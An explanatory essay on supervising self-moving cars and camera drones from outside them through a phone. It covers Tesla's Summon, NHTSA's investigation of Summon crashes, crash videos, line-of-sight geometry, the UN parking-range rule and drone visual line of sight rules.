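# Supervising an autonomous machine from outside it through a phone screen

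## The machine, the person outside it, and the phone

Some cars and camera drones move by themselves while the person responsible for them stands outside and watches through a phone or tablet. A driver can get out, open an app, and have the empty car park itself or drive across a car park to them. A camera drone flies and films on its own for minutes at a time while someone on the ground watches the live picture. Makers, regulators and engineers call the person outside a user, operator, remote driver or pilot, among other names. "Supervisor" fits best, since the person's main duty is to watch the machine and stop it before it hits something.

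A modest version for cars is remote controlled parking, the UN rules' name for a car parking itself while its driver stands nearby with a key fob or phone. The driver no longer has the sounds and mirrors available inside the car. Mercedes cars cancel parking by phone once the person moves more than 3 metres away, according to Daimler's manual. Kia's *Remote Smart Parking Assist operation* gives a limit of 4 metres for the key fob. Tesla's Summon, which moves an empty car under phone control, allows far more distance and leaves far more of the driving to the software.

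### A Summon session

Tesla released Smart Summon in 2019 and replaced it with Actually Smart Summon in September 2024. *Summon*, a chapter of Tesla's Model S owner's manual, describes the procedure for the newer feature.

Before the supervisor can start a session, the car must be in Park on private property with its doors shut, and the phone must be within about 85 metres. (The limit in Tesla's *Smart Summon*, the chapter on the older feature, was 65 metres.) The supervisor presses Summon in the app to see live pictures from the car's cameras, then chooses a destination. "Come to Me" uses the phone's GPS position, and "Go to Target" uses a pin the supervisor drags across a map. The car starts moving when the supervisor presses and holds either button.

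From then on, the software shifts the car into Drive or Reverse, turns on the headlights, leaves the bay and steers around obstacles or stops for them. The supervisor can't steer and chooses only the end point of the route. A simpler mode, Dumb Summon, only moves the car straight forwards or backwards. According to Electrek's *Tesla increases Actually Smart Summon speed by 33% in new FSD update* (2026), Tesla raised the top speed from 6 to 8 mph (13 km/h) in May 2026, but only for cars with its AI4 computer. In a test by InsideEVs, the car got stuck for a few minutes while backing out of a parking space.

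While the car moves, the phone shows what Tesla calls "some of the camera feeds". Tesla still recommends a direct line of sight to the car and its surroundings so that the supervisor can catch what the car misses. Tesla warns that the car may not stop for very low objects such as some kerbs and may not react to all oncoming or side traffic, and that its cameras have blind spots near the front fenders.

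The car moves only while the supervisor holds down a button on the phone, and it stops when they let go. Tesla warns of a "slight delay" between release and stop, which depends on the connection between the phone and the car. But in the same chapter, Tesla promises that in Dumb Summon the car stops "immediately" on release, which is hard to reconcile with the warning.

A session can also end without any decision by the supervisor. It cancels if somebody opens a door, something blocks the path, or the phone goes to sleep or loses its connection to the car. The car slows to 5 km/h when it is more than 85 metres from the phone and pauses beyond 100 metres, and the session ends beyond 105. The phone vibrates and shows a message as this happens. No session runs past 475 metres of travel or seven and a half minutes.

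Nothing on that list depends on whether the supervisor can see the car. Distance is a crude proxy for sight, because a supervisor 85 metres away might be across an open car park or behind two walls. Tesla allows only 15 metres in its manual for China, so the longer range looks like a policy choice rather than a measured limit on how far away a person can supervise.

### An app-controlled drone flight

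DJI, a Chinese company, makes many of the camera drones that people fly by app. DroneXL (2025) describes two controllers for DJI's Mini 5 Pro, one that holds the owner's smartphone and one with a built-in screen. Some models can fly without either. DJI's (2025) manual for the small Flip describes a mode called Mobile App Control, in which the phone alone is the controller.

The drone dealer heliguy lists the steps for a flight with the DJI Fly app. The supervisor puts the drone on level ground and chooses in the settings whether it should fly around obstacles ("Bypass") or stop ("Brake"). The supervisor also sets the height for the automatic flight home, which should clear any structure nearby. Once the app shows a good satellite position, the supervisor taps the take-off icon, then presses and holds. The drone rises and hovers by itself.

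After that the supervisor can fly by hand, watching the live video, or leave most of the flying to the software. In the Air 2S manual, DJI (2021) describes modes in which the drone follows or circles a subject while sensing obstacles in its path. The Air 2S can reach 68.4 km/h, more than five times the top speed of Summon, and stay up for 31 minutes. It can also return to its starting point automatically. On a support page for the Mini 5 Pro, DJI explains that when that drone returns in the dark, it detects obstacles with a forward-facing laser sensor and climbs to clear them. If it reaches its altitude limit on the way up, it hovers there, and somebody has to decide what to do next.

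To land the drone, the supervisor taps an icon and again presses and holds, and the drone descends and switches off its motors. The long press only confirms a command, so lifting a finger from the app leaves the drone in the air with its battery running down, whereas lifting a finger from the Summon button stops the car. The Flip manual also covers stopping the motors in mid-flight, which makes the drone fall.

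### Supervising, remote driving and remote assistance

Flying a drone by hand is a different job from watching it follow a cyclist, and the difference affects what anyone can fairly ask of the person.

Remote driving, in the plain sense, is steering and braking a vehicle from outside it. *Taxonomy and Survey on Remote Human Input Systems for Driving Automation Systems* (Bogdoll, Orf and colleagues, 2021) describes the setup at the self-driving company Voyage. The remote driver sat at a workstation with controls for steering, throttle and brake, and received the raw camera images and a simplified model of the surroundings. A separate system could stop the car or limit its speed to avoid a collision.

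Remote assistance is advice to a vehicle that remains responsible for its own safety. SAE International's *J3016* (2021), the engineering standard that defines most of these terms, gives the example of a driverless car that stops for an object that appears too large to drive over. A person looks through the car's cameras, sees that the object is an empty bag, and tells the car to proceed. The car does all the driving. Bogdoll and colleagues point out that the person doesn't have to respond in real time. A slow answer delays the passengers, but the car is already stopped.

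Supervising combines the harder parts of both jobs. Like the adviser, someone running Summon does not steer, so they cannot swerve or edge the car over. But the car is moving, so the stop command has to reach it in time to keep it from hitting an obstacle.

The literature does not reliably distinguish these roles. Bogdoll and colleagues compared about thirty standards, companies, research groups and laws and found many overlapping terms. *Updating our understanding of situation awareness in relation to remote operators of autonomous vehicles* (Mutzenich, Durant and colleagues, 2021) uses "remote assistance" for breakdown calls and customer service, and "remote management" for advising the vehicle. SAE International calls a person who parks a car by key fob a "remote driver", even if that person is standing a few steps away.

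The British standards body is stricter about distance, limiting "remote driving" to people beyond line of sight, but its definition of the task is looser and includes people who only monitor the surroundings, ready to make an immediate safety-critical intervention (BSI, 2023). Under that definition, a Summon user who walks indoors and loses sight of the car becomes a remote driver. Newspapers use the term even more loosely, as in Insurance Journal's headline about Summon, *NHTSA Ends Probe Into Tesla Remote Driving Feature After Software Updates* (2026).

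### Level 2

SAE International sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 to 5, according to who steers, who controls speed, and who detects and responds to objects and events. At Level 1 the system either steers or controls speed. At Level 2 it does both, but it detects and responds to only some objects and events, so a human driver has to do the rest and supervise throughout. At Level 3 the system does all the driving and prompts a person to take over when it cannot continue. From Level 4 upwards it needs no one to stand by.

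Tesla classifies Summon as Level 2, according to *Actually Smart Summon sessions resulting in low-speed impacts* (2026), the document with which NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, closed its investigation of Summon crashes. The classification fits the manual, since the car steers and controls its speed while Tesla tells the user to watch continually because the car will miss things. One of the SAE standard's Level 2 examples closely resembles Summon. A driver gets out near a parking space and holds down a button on the key fob while the car parks itself, then releases the button when a dog walks into the car's path.

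Under the SAE scheme, the manufacturer assigns the level based on the design and the instructions to users. Testing the car cannot establish it. "Level 2" therefore describes what Tesla expects the supervisor to do, and is not evidence that a person holding a phone can do it.

In another SAE example, the owner of a car with Level 4 parking sends it off to find a space, goes shopping, and calls it back afterwards. To a bystander, the empty car driving up to its owner would look just like Summon, but the Level 4 owner, unlike a Summon user, has no duty to watch it.

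SAE's definition of "supervise" also asks for more than watching. It covers monitoring the system and responding when it does something wrong. Somebody who sees the obstacle but has no means of stopping the car in time has done only the first part. (SAE describes its levels as technical and not legal, and the law has its own definitions of a driver.)

### What the driver's seat provides

Most Level 2 supervision happens in the driver's seat, where a good deal of help comes free.

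The obvious loss is the brake pedal, which a driver can press lightly or hard and which works without a phone connection. The button in the app is either pressed or released, and the release signal has to travel to the car. When NHTSA opened its investigation, it noted in *Crash incidents during Actually Smart Summon sessions* (2025) that Actually Smart Summon had brought longer range and live camera feeds, but also more latency, the delay between an event and its appearance on the screen or between a command and the car's response.

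A driver can use the mirrors, look through the windows and turn around, while the person with the phone gets the views that the app offers. In the incidents that NHTSA reviewed, those views did not show the full 360 degrees around the vehicle.

A person supervising the car from outside through a phone also loses the sound and felt motion that a driver has. A driver may hear a shout, a horn or the first scrape of a bumper, whereas Tesla's instructions for Summon describe pictures and vibration on the phone but no sound from the car. For felt motion, SAE International gives the example of a burst tyre, which a person in the car notices because the car pulls to one side. At parking speed, the more useful sensation is probably the small lurch by which a driver notices that the car has begun to roll, and which way.

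The last difference is that a driver could be hurt in a collision, while a supervisor indoors risks an insurance claim. It is hard to know how much this matters at 8 mph, since most people care about damage to their car even when they are outside it.

Mutzenich and colleagues argue that a person's awareness of the situation differs when they are not physically in the vehicle, and they want designers to give remote operators a stronger sense of being in it. They are writing about professional remote operators, who have training and purpose-built equipment that a car owner with a phone lacks.

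A person standing beside the car can see the ground along its sides, which the bodywork hides from someone in the driver's seat. But Daimler warns Mercedes owners that their view of the car's surroundings may be limited during remote parking. According to a summary by EVS, the Estonian standards body, the international standard for such systems (ISO 20900) covers both a driver in the seat and a "remote driver" elsewhere with the vehicle in their line of sight.

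### The car and the bollard

We can compare these positions using one example. A car is parked nose-first in a bay, with a low bollard 1 metre behind its rear bumper. It starts to reverse out by itself, and its software does not detect the bollard. One person is responsible for stopping the car.

In the first case, that person sits in the driver's seat with a foot near the brake. In the second, the car is empty and the supervisor stands 3 metres away, the farthest Mercedes allows, with a thumb holding down the button. In the third, the supervisor is indoors, within range and with a working connection, but has only the phone's view of the car. The car, the bollard and the metre between them are the same in all three cases.

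The example is ordinary. NHTSA found that summoned cars most often hit parking gates, adjacent parked vehicles and short bollards, typically early in a session, in manoeuvres such as reversing close to an obstacle. Supervising from indoors goes against Tesla's advice to ensure a clear line of sight before starting, but nothing in the listed conditions would end the session.

In all three places, the person is supervising a Level 2 system and has the same duty to watch it and be ready to stop it. What can the person in each place know about the bollard, and how soon? Can they stop the car within the metre from any of these places? If the answers differ by place, should the duty stay the same?

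## Crashes of summoned cars: the reports and the videos

The fullest public record of Summon crashes is PE24033, an investigation that NHTSA ran from January 2025 to April 2026. "PE" stands for preliminary evaluation, the agency's first formal step when it suspects a defect. Short bollards like the one in that example appear repeatedly in the record. Most of the other public evidence is video, which owners and bystanders began posting within days of Smart Summon's release in 2019.

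### The opening of PE24033

When NHTSA opened the investigation on 6 January 2025, it had one owner's complaint of a crash during an Actually Smart Summon session and had reviewed at least three media reports of similar crashes. In each, the car failed to detect a post or a parked vehicle. Another 12 complaints described crashes of the same type with the older Smart Summon. The investigation covered an estimated 2,585,000 cars, all with "Full Self-Driving", the optional Tesla package that includes Summon.

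NHTSA knew of several owners who said they had too little time to prevent the crash, whether they relied on what they could see or let go of the button. EVXL's *NHTSA Probes 2.6 Million Teslas After ‘Smart Summon’ Crashes Into Parked Cars* (2025) describes a Model Y in Henderson, Nevada, that "abruptly turned left and struck a parked vehicle", and a Model 3 in Houston that hit a parked car with a passenger inside. Tesla had reported none of the crashes under NHTSA's standing order on crash reports, which covers publicly accessible roads.

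Ten days later the agency sent Tesla a list of questions. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE24033-01* (2025) defines the suspected defect as any of three conditions: the car fails to detect or respond to its surroundings, the operator has too little situation awareness or reaction time, or the app malfunctions, lags or loses its connection. Under this definition, a car could be defective because the person outside it couldn't tell in time what it was about to do.

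NHTSA asked Tesla for the number of Summon sessions, their duration and distance, and the number in which the car braked by itself to avoid a collision. For each crash, it asked for details that would help show whether the supervisor could have prevented it: how far away the supervisor was, how fast the car was going at impact, what alerts the supervisor received, how long before the crash the last alert came, and how long before or after the impact the supervisor released the button. It also asked what human factors work Tesla had done on the app, including any studies of controlling a partly automated car from outside.

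Tesla answered in three parts between February and April 2025. With each part it sent a letter asking NHTSA to keep the marked material secret "in perpetuity", beginning with *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2025). That material included the number and duration of sessions and, later, Tesla's own assessment of the alleged defect. The last letter covered Tesla's design and testing methods. Tesla argued that competitors could use the information to improve their own technology and that "nefarious actors" could use it to smear the brand. The argument about competitors is reasonable for testing methods, but it is harder to see how the number of sessions would help another company build a better parking feature.

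### The 159 incidents

NHTSA closed the investigation on 3 April 2026. By then it had counted 159 incidents, 97 of them crashes. Nobody was hurt, no airbag went off and no car needed a tow truck. Owners had reported 17 incidents directly to the agency, which learned of the other 142 through Tesla.

NHTSA's *Opening Resume ODI Report Identification Numbers* (2025) lists 13 complaints and NHTSA's *Closing Resume ODI Report Identification Numbers* (2026) lists 17, but only two numbers appear on both lists. The other 11 original complaints dropped out, presumably because they concerned the older Smart Summon. The two features were not fully separated, though, since at least one complaint on the closing list describes a crash in June 2024, three months before Actually Smart Summon came out.

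NHTSA wrote that in almost all the incidents "the system or person using the app" had failed to fully detect the surroundings or respond to them properly. The agency does not break down how many of these failures were the car's and how many were the supervisor's. It also says that supervisors could not easily judge during the first manoeuvres whether the car was about to hit something, because the app did not give them a full 360-degree view. Someone indoors with only the phone may not be able to see a bollard behind the bumper.

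NHTSA describes the supervisor's response in only three crashes, and the supervisor did not stop the car in any of them. In one, the car did not yield to a gate arm across the exit lane of a garage. In the other two, both in car parks, snow partly or fully covered the forward-facing cameras, and the obstructed picture was visible in the app the whole time. The software did not detect the blockage, and the cars drove into unoccupied parked vehicles.

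NHTSA does not say where the two supervisors in the snow crashes were standing or what they were looking at, so it is unclear whether they missed something in front of them, though these look like the clearest cases of that. A supervisor who followed Tesla's recommendation to watch the car directly might have had little reason to study the camera feed. One who did see a white patch on the screen might have assumed that the car would not drive with its camera blocked.

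Some individual complaints give the owner's position. In VehicleFlaws' *NHTSA Complaint #11635046*, the owner of a Model X describes summoning it outside a cinema in June 2024 from less than 20 feet (6 metres) away "with clear visibility". That is roughly what Tesla recommends, but the car turned sharply as it left its bay and hit the car parked next to it. The owner does not say whether or when they released the button. According to the owner, Tesla investigated for three months but would not share the results in writing or pay for the damage.

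Other owners seem to have relied on the car to protect itself. One in Alabama, whose car scraped another, complained in VehicleFlaws' *NHTSA Complaint #11579954* that the safety features meant to prevent this had not worked. An owner in California used Smart Summon because of a disability and said it had never failed before. Then, according to VehicleFlaws' *NHTSA Complaint #11607101*, the car suddenly reversed, veered left, ran over the lane bumpers and hit a pole. However, an owner whose Model 3 hit a pole in 2023 wrote in a complaint reproduced by AI Analytics (2023) that the feature had failed several times before, which he found acceptable in a beta product.

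### Six software updates

Tesla sent six software updates to the affected cars during the investigation. NHTSA describes them as follows.

| Date | Update number | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 15 January 2025 | 578998 and 579185 | Add a check for blocked cameras |
| 20 January 2025 | 578752 | Misses fewer blockages from snow or condensation |
| 30 January 2025 | 580322 | Misses fewer blockages from snow or condensation |
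| 6 February 2025 | 578839 | Improves the reaction to moving gates, using a network that estimates which parts of the space around the car are occupied |
| 20 November 2025 | 580514 | Adds object detections from a separate neural network |

Tesla released the first two quickly, the day before NHTSA sent its questions. But four of the six deal with blocked cameras, which the agency links to two of the 97 crashes. Tesla had worked on this problem before. Its 2024 release notes, which the owners' app Tessie reproduces in *Version 2024.33.25*, listed "Improved Blocked Camera Aborts".

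All the changes NHTSA describes are to the car's perception. None gives the supervisor a fuller view in the app, a faster stop or a shorter range. This may be the right priority, since the supervisor doesn't need to spot the bollard if the car detects it. But when the car misses something, the supervisor still has the same incomplete view and the same button as before.

NHTSA's own description of the problem also shifted in emphasis. In January 2025 it included operators having too little time to react. When the investigation closed, it covered the system's limited perception of its environment and its response to gates and blocked cameras. The closing summary gives no measurements of connection delay, the supervisor's distance from the car or the timing of button releases, although the agency had asked Tesla about all three.

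According to Electrek's *NHTSA closes Tesla Smart Summon probe after 159 incidents*, NHTSA determined that the updates had adequately addressed the issues. But NHTSA's stated reason for closing the probe was only that incidents were rare and minor. It added that closing the case "does not constitute a finding that a safety-related defect does not exist", and it can return to the matter.

### How often it happens

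NHTSA puts the rate at "a fraction of 1%" of "millions" of sessions and gives no exact count. Two million is the smallest number that fits the word. On that assumption:

- 159 incidents ÷ 2,000,000 sessions = about 0.008%, or 1 in 12,600
- 97 crashes ÷ 2,000,000 sessions = about 0.005%, or 1 in 20,600

At that rate, someone who summoned a car twice a day would have one incident in about 17 years. With 10 million sessions, the rate would fall to about 1 in 63,000.

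Some press coverage made the incident rate seem higher than it was. Engadget's *NHTSA closes probe into Tesla's remote parking crashes* has "less than one percent", which is true but suggests a much bigger number. CarComplaints' *Tesla 'Actually Smart Summon' Crash Investigation Closed* gave the rate as "only 1%". One percent of two million sessions would be 20,000 incidents, more than a hundred times what NHTSA counted. Coverage of the crash count was more accurate, and the Reuters story in Claims Journal, *US Ends Probe into Tesla Remote Driving Feature After Software Updates* (2026), fairly rounds it to about 100.

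The bigger weakness is the count of 159 incidents. NHTSA took it from complaints made to it or passed on by Tesla, and many people who scrape a bumper never complain to anyone. An owner whose car hits their own garage has nobody to claim against except Tesla. Even among those who did complain, few went to NHTSA, which learned of 142 of the incidents only through Tesla. If owners reported one incident in ten, the true rate would be about 1 in 1,260 sessions, and our twice-a-day user would have an incident in less than two years. If they reported one in a hundred, the rate would be about 1 in 126, or 0.8%. That is still "a fraction of 1%", so NHTSA's phrase could describe anything from a very rare event to a fairly common one.

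Sessions are also short, so a rate per session looks better than a rate per kilometre. Tesla limits each session to 475 metres. If every session ran to that limit, 12,600 of them would total about 6,000 km, or about 630 km if the typical session were 50 metres. The session is probably the fairer unit for car parks, since most of these impacts came in the first few metres, although one incident every 630 km would be alarming on a motorway. The useful comparison would be with how often human drivers scrape something when leaving a parking space, including unreported scrapes, but NHTSA does not provide it.

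Whatever its true value, the rate measures how the car and the supervisor perform together. If the car heads for a parked SUV and the supervisor lets go in time to stop it, the session counts as a success. The rate therefore cannot show how often the software would have hit something by itself, or how often supervisors prevented a crash.

### The first videos, 2019

A few videos do show a user intervening in time to prevent a crash. Roddie Hasan of Dallas filmed one in the first days of Smart Summon. His Tesla left its space and started across a driveway as an SUV came round the corner, and the two nearly collided. Hasan told Reuters, in a story carried by Insurance Journal (2019), that he had expected the Tesla to stop for the other car and took his finger off the button when he saw that it wasn't slowing down. People rightly shared the clip as a failure of Summon, but it also shows a supervisor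 who could see the scene noticing a mistake and acting on it before an impact.

Other clips from that week are harder to use. One owner posted that he had tried the feature in his empty driveway and that the car went forward and "ran into the side of garage" (quoted in Autoblog, 2019). Tesla's supporters attacked him for making unverified claims, and its detractors for trusting the company. According to InsideEVs' *First Report Of Accident With Tesla Smart Summon Emerges*, some accused him of staging the crash, partly because he had not tweeted since 2015. InsideEVs could not reach him and was not sure which version of the software he had. He did not say in his posts where he stood or when he let go of the button.

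The same article has a better-documented case. The owner was sitting in a tractor when his Tesla, running an earlier version of Summon, steered into a column and scuffed a mirror. We know where he was only because he told a reporter.

Sometimes the claim about the supervisor comes from a third party. KTLA reproduced a post saying that an owner "clearly had no line-of-sight" to the car for over two minutes in a busy car park. The poster was sharing somebody else's clip and mocking the feature. The claim could well be right, but a clip is poor evidence of what someone standing away from the camera could see.

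Smart Summon also worked well for some owners. Reuters described a white Tesla that drove around a car park for more than a minute and safely reached its owner, who called it "a very profound moment". Reuters' *Videos show near crashes by Tesla vehicles using parking function* (2019) also notes that some users shared posts showing the feature working normally. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, said owners had used Smart Summon more than 550,000 times in the first few days. NHTSA gathered information that autumn but did not announce a formal investigation.

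### The parked jet, 2022

The best-known Summon video is from Felts Field, an airport in Spokane, Washington. In April 2022, a Model Y with nobody inside drove steadily into the tail of a parked Cirrus Vision Jet and spun it around. The attendee who posted the video said the owner had summoned the car. Hawkins, in *A Tesla vehicle using ‘Smart Summon’ appears to crash*, describes the video as a phone recording of security camera footage and notes that the car then pushed the jet across the tarmac. Neither the poster nor the airport answered his questions.

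The supervisor's position is unconfirmed. Bateman (2022), in *Watch a driverless Tesla plough into a '$3.5m' private jet*, cites another Reddit user, who claimed to have witnessed the collision and said that the owner was inside a nearby hangar. AVweb, in *‘Summoned’ Tesla Hits VisionJet*, reasoned that the owner "had to be on hand" because the feature apparently works only within line of sight. If AVweb meant that the software checks for line of sight, it was mistaken, since Tesla's rule was only an instruction to the user. Electrek thought the owner wasn't paying attention, because there seemed to be plenty of time to see where the car was heading.

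Each account fits the footage. The owner may have been in the hangar with no view of the car, or outside and looking at something else, or watching and confident that the car would stop. AVweb speculated that the car's sensors did not look high enough to register a raised tail. If so, the car's behaviour would not have warned a confident owner. The most telling detail is that the car kept pushing after the impact. Smart Summon stops when the user lets go, so if Summon was driving, the owner was probably still holding the button. This suggests that the owner did not know what had happened, but does not explain why.

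### The late 2024 reports

In October 2024, NBC Washington's *‘No one in the car’* reported that an empty Model Y had scraped the back of a woman's parked car at a Maryland shopping centre while she was sitting in it. The Tesla's owner was using Summon for the first time and was as shocked as she was. As in Spokane, the car "kept going after impact", according to the woman, so the owner either had not yet let go of the button or had let go and was waiting for the car to stop. NBC does not report where he was.

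Jalopnik's *To The Shock Of No One, Tesla Owners Are Still Crashing* points out that the segment leaves the software version unclear. The segment aired in October, but the crash happened in the summer, so it cannot have involved the newer Actually Smart Summon, which Tesla released in September.

For the same report, David Aylor of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which crash-tests cars, demonstrated Smart Summon in a Model 3. The car came to him without trouble on the first try and drove around a simulated pedestrian on another. Later it turned towards a car between two rows and seemed unable to determine which way to go. When it turned towards an SUV, Aylor stopped it. On the last try it appears to have hit the kerb.

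Here the viewer knows who was supervising, where he was and what he did. But Aylor is a safety tester who was expecting trouble, so his quick stop is weak evidence of how a first-time user would react at a shopping centre. The demonstration also illustrates under-reporting. In a handful of tries there was one rescue and one apparent contact with a kerb, and an ordinary owner would probably have reported neither.

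### What a clip leaves out

Posted videos cannot give a crash rate because nobody knows how many sessions went unfilmed or unposted. A hundred clips of crashes could come from a thousand sessions or from ten million. Crashes and near misses spread because they are funny or alarming, while fans also post successes. A week with many crash videos may only mean that many people tried a new feature at once.

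Clips are better evidence that a type of failure can happen than of how often it happens. One authentic video of a Tesla failing to slow for an SUV is enough to show that the software could miss a moving car. But the camera is usually pointed at the car and leaves out the supervisor, and both must be in view to tell what the supervisor could see and when they let go of the button.

A car's log can supply some of the facts about a crash. In 2016 a Utah owner, Jared Overton, found his Tesla with its windscreen smashed against an overhanging trailer. He said he had parked, stood near the car for about 30 seconds and gone into a shop before it moved. According to Fortune (2016), Tesla replied that its data showed Overton activating an early version of Summon, which started seconds later. If the log was accurate, it establishes when the session began, but Tesla held the data and had an interest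 in the answer. The log also doesn't show whether Overton knew he had started the car.

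## Line of sight: what the supervisor's own eyes provide

A supervisor has line of sight when they see the machine and its surroundings without a camera. This includes seeing the machine, seeing whatever it might hit, and being close enough to judge the gap between them, but a supervisor may have only some of these.

Standards bodies and car makers differ in what they ask of the supervisor. ISO's parking standard (2023) requires line of sight only to the car. Mercedes-Benz tells phone users to make sure no people, animals or objects are in the manoeuvring range. Tesla recommends a clear view of the car and its surroundings. None of the three asks that the supervisor be able to judge distance, such as telling one metre from two.

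### The bollard from 3 metres away

In the bollard example, a supervisor 3 metres from a car has to stop it before it reverses into a low bollard 1 metre behind the rear bumper. If they stand on the pavement in front of the car's nose, they can see the car well, but it hides the bollard completely. Suppose their eyes are 1.6 metres above the ground and the car is 4.7 metres long and 1.45 metres high. Their lowest line of sight over the roof is still about 1.35 metres above the ground when it reaches the bollard, far above the bollard's top. Looking through the windows doesn't help much, because the boot is in the way.

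If the supervisor walks round to the back, they can see both the bumper and the bollard, but how well they can judge the gap depends on where they stand. From the side they see the full metre of ground between the two, while from directly behind they are looking along it, and it appears very thin as they move away. The table gives the angle the gap takes up in their view on level ground.

| Distance from supervisor to bollard | Gap from the side | Gap from directly behind |
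|---|---|---|
| 6 m | 9.5° | 2.1° |
| 10 m | 5.7° | 0.8° |
| 15 m | 3.8° | 0.4° |
| 85 m | 0.7° | 0.013° |

The full moon is about half a degree wide, and a person with normal eyesight can make out detail down to about 0.017°. At 85 metres, the farthest a user can be when starting a Summon session, the gap seen from directly behind is too small to make out. A supervisor there could have an unobstructed view of the car and the bollard and still be unable to tell whether they were touching. Shadows and the changing size of the car would offer some clues, but probably not good ones for the last metre.

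### The UN limit on parking range

UN Regulation No. 79, on steering equipment, allows remote-controlled parking only while the driver's handheld device is within 6 metres of the car. Experts at a May 2026 meeting of the UN working party on automated vehicles recalled that the limit came from "a line-of-sight consideration translated into a maximum distance", according to *UN R79*, a page on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules. Presumably a maximum distance was easier to test than line of sight.

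The 6-metre distance has caused trouble for drivers parking a car with a trailer. A driver may want to stand behind the trailer to watch its far end, but the distance was measured from the car. GlobalAutoRegs (2024) reports that the UN forum that votes on vehicle rules adopted a change for cars with trailers in June 2024.

In May 2026 two industry groups, OICA for car makers and CLEPA for parts suppliers, asked for 15 metres. Their practical complaint was that the car estimates its distance from the key or phone by radio, and in a garage the estimate varies with reflections and with how the driver holds the device. To be sure of staying under 6 metres, a manufacturer has to stop the car at a much shorter distance. The groups put the usable range at 2 or 3 metres, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R79*.

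The cut-offs in Daimler's and Kia's manuals, 3 and 4 metres, are close to that figure. Kia's *Remote Operation* also warns that the range may vary near transmission towers and broadcasting stations. If manufacturers kept the same 3- or 4-metre margin under a 15-metre limit, drivers would have 11 or 12 metres to use.

The groups also argued on safety grounds that a driver who can stand farther back has smaller blind areas. This is partly right. Suppose the supervisor is again in front of the car's nose, and the car is 1.85 metres wide. From 3 metres away, the car hides low objects across a strip about 11 metres wide, measured 10 metres behind the car. From 15 metres away, the strip is less than 4 metres wide there, so a small child walking towards the car would probably come into view sooner. But the bollard and the ground directly behind the bumper are hidden from both positions.

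The driver has to move to the side or the rear to see the bollard. With a usable range of 2 or 3 metres, they can do this only by staying right beside a moving car. The longer range would give them better places to stand, but it wouldn't ensure that they choose one.

The industry's evidence was weaker. Industry groups said that longer-range systems had been in use in large markets "without identified safety threats", but NHTSA had published its count of 97 Summon crashes only the month before. To defend the claim, the groups would need to argue either that Summon is not remote controlled parking or that a scraped bumper is not a safety threat.

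The groups named China, Canada and the US as large markets that do not regulate the range. China's expert objected that the justification was inaccurate about China. Two Chinese automotive bodies told the same meeting that China was preparing national standards for assisted and automated parking, with approval expected by the end of 2026 and in early 2027 (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026). They also argued that the UN rules lack specific requirements and tests for parking functions.

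Canada's expert wanted more data and asked about misuse. Norway's expert brought up obstacles, which are a problem for any limit in metres. The present rule allows a driver to stand 5 metres away behind a concrete pillar but not 8 metres away in an empty car park.

In September the industry groups proposed a compromise that would raise the limit to 10 metres, or to 15 with direct line of sight between the remote-control device and the vehicle (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026). The working party adopted an amended text based on this proposal, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R79* (2026), and the UN forum is due to vote on it in March 2027. Japan's representative asked for continued collection of accident data and for information on changes in user behaviour. The working party supported the request, which suggests that the data is still limited.

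The new condition applies to the phone, not the driver's eyes. People usually hold a phone in front of them, so a driver whose phone is in view of the car can usually see the car too. But the driver may be looking at the screen or talking to a friend, and a clear line to the car does not guarantee a clear line to the bollard. Drivers would be allowed to stand between 6 and 10 metres away without meeting any condition about sight, even though sight was the reason for the 6-metre limit.

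I would still expect the compromise to work tolerably for most parking.

A person with an unobstructed view can see a one-metre gap from any side at 15 metres. A 15-metre limit is far stricter than the 85 metres Tesla allows for Summon, which does not check whether the supervisor can see the car.

### The visual line of sight rule for drones

Drone pilots have a rule about how they must see the aircraft. In 2012 the US Congress defined a model aircraft as one flown "within visual line of sight of the person operating the aircraft". The safety code of the Academy of Model Aeronautics, a hobbyists' association, added that the pilot must keep visual contact with no aid except prescribed corrective lenses, which rules out binoculars and live video. Both texts appear in the *Aviation Investigation Final Report* from the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) on a 2017 collision near Hoffman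 Island, New York.

Under Part 107, the US Federal Aviation Administration's 2016 rule for certified drone pilots, the pilot must be able to see the drone well enough to know its position, height and direction. They must also be able to watch the surrounding air for other aircraft and make sure that the drone endangers nobody.

A camera on the drone can't provide that view because it points away from the drone, usually forwards, and leaves out whatever is approaching from behind, above or the side. A person watching the drone from the ground also sees the sky around it, and may notice a helicopter long before it enters the camera's picture. Near obstacles, the narrow picture also makes it harder for a pilot to know where the edges of the drone are. If the radio link fails, the picture is lost, and a pilot who has been flying by video may not know where in the sky to look for the drone.

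A visual observer is a second person who watches the drone and the sky and tells the pilot what they see. Under Part 107, the observer can watch while the pilot studies the screen, but the pilot must still be able to see the drone when they look up, so having an observer doesn't allow the drone to fly farther away. Congress went further for hobbyists in 2018 and let an observer standing beside the pilot keep line of sight on the pilot's behalf, which allows hobbyists to fly while wearing video goggles.

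Summon has no such role. A friend standing behind the car could easily see the bollard, but the supervisor has the button, so the friend would have to shout and the supervisor would have to react.

### Judging distance and direction by eye

Seeing a drone is easier than judging how close it is to a tree. In *Aiding Depth Perception in Initial Drone Training* (2025), Murray, Richardson and colleagues tested how well 93 first-year university students could judge such distances. Each student flew a small DJI drone towards an obstacle 20 metres away and then towards another at 50 metres. A researcher called for a stop at a roughly random moment, and the student estimated the gap between the hovering drone and the obstacle. The researchers measured the true gap with a laser. Of the students, 38 used only their eyes, while the other 55 could also look at live video from the drone.

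At 20 metres the video made no significant difference, and the average error was around 1.5 metres in both groups. At 50 metres the students without video were off by about 5.4 metres on average, and those with video by about 2.4 metres.

To explain the difference, Murray and colleagues cite earlier research in which people judged distances very accurately out to 20 or 30 metres. "Very accurately" seems too strong for their own students, since the true gaps at the nearer obstacle were only 1.7 to 6.2 metres. An error of 1.5 metres is larger than the space between the car and the bollard. A car is probably easier to judge than a drone in the air, though, because the supervisor can compare the car's position with painted lines and kerbs.

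Most students thought the drone was closer to the obstacle than it was, which is a safe error. Video made the estimates at 50 metres more accurate, but it also led more students to overestimate the gap, about 14 of the 55 with video compared with 3 of the 38 without it. The numbers are small, and the researchers do not treat the difference as a danger, but a supervisor who overestimates the gap is more likely to stop the drone too late.

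The test was also easier than real supervision. The drone hovered, the obstacles stayed still, and students with video spent 60 to 90 seconds on each estimate. At top speed, DJI's Air 2S covers 5.4 metres in less than a third of a second. Murray and colleagues worry that a helpful camera picture could make beginners overconfident and tempt them to fly farther than they can really see.

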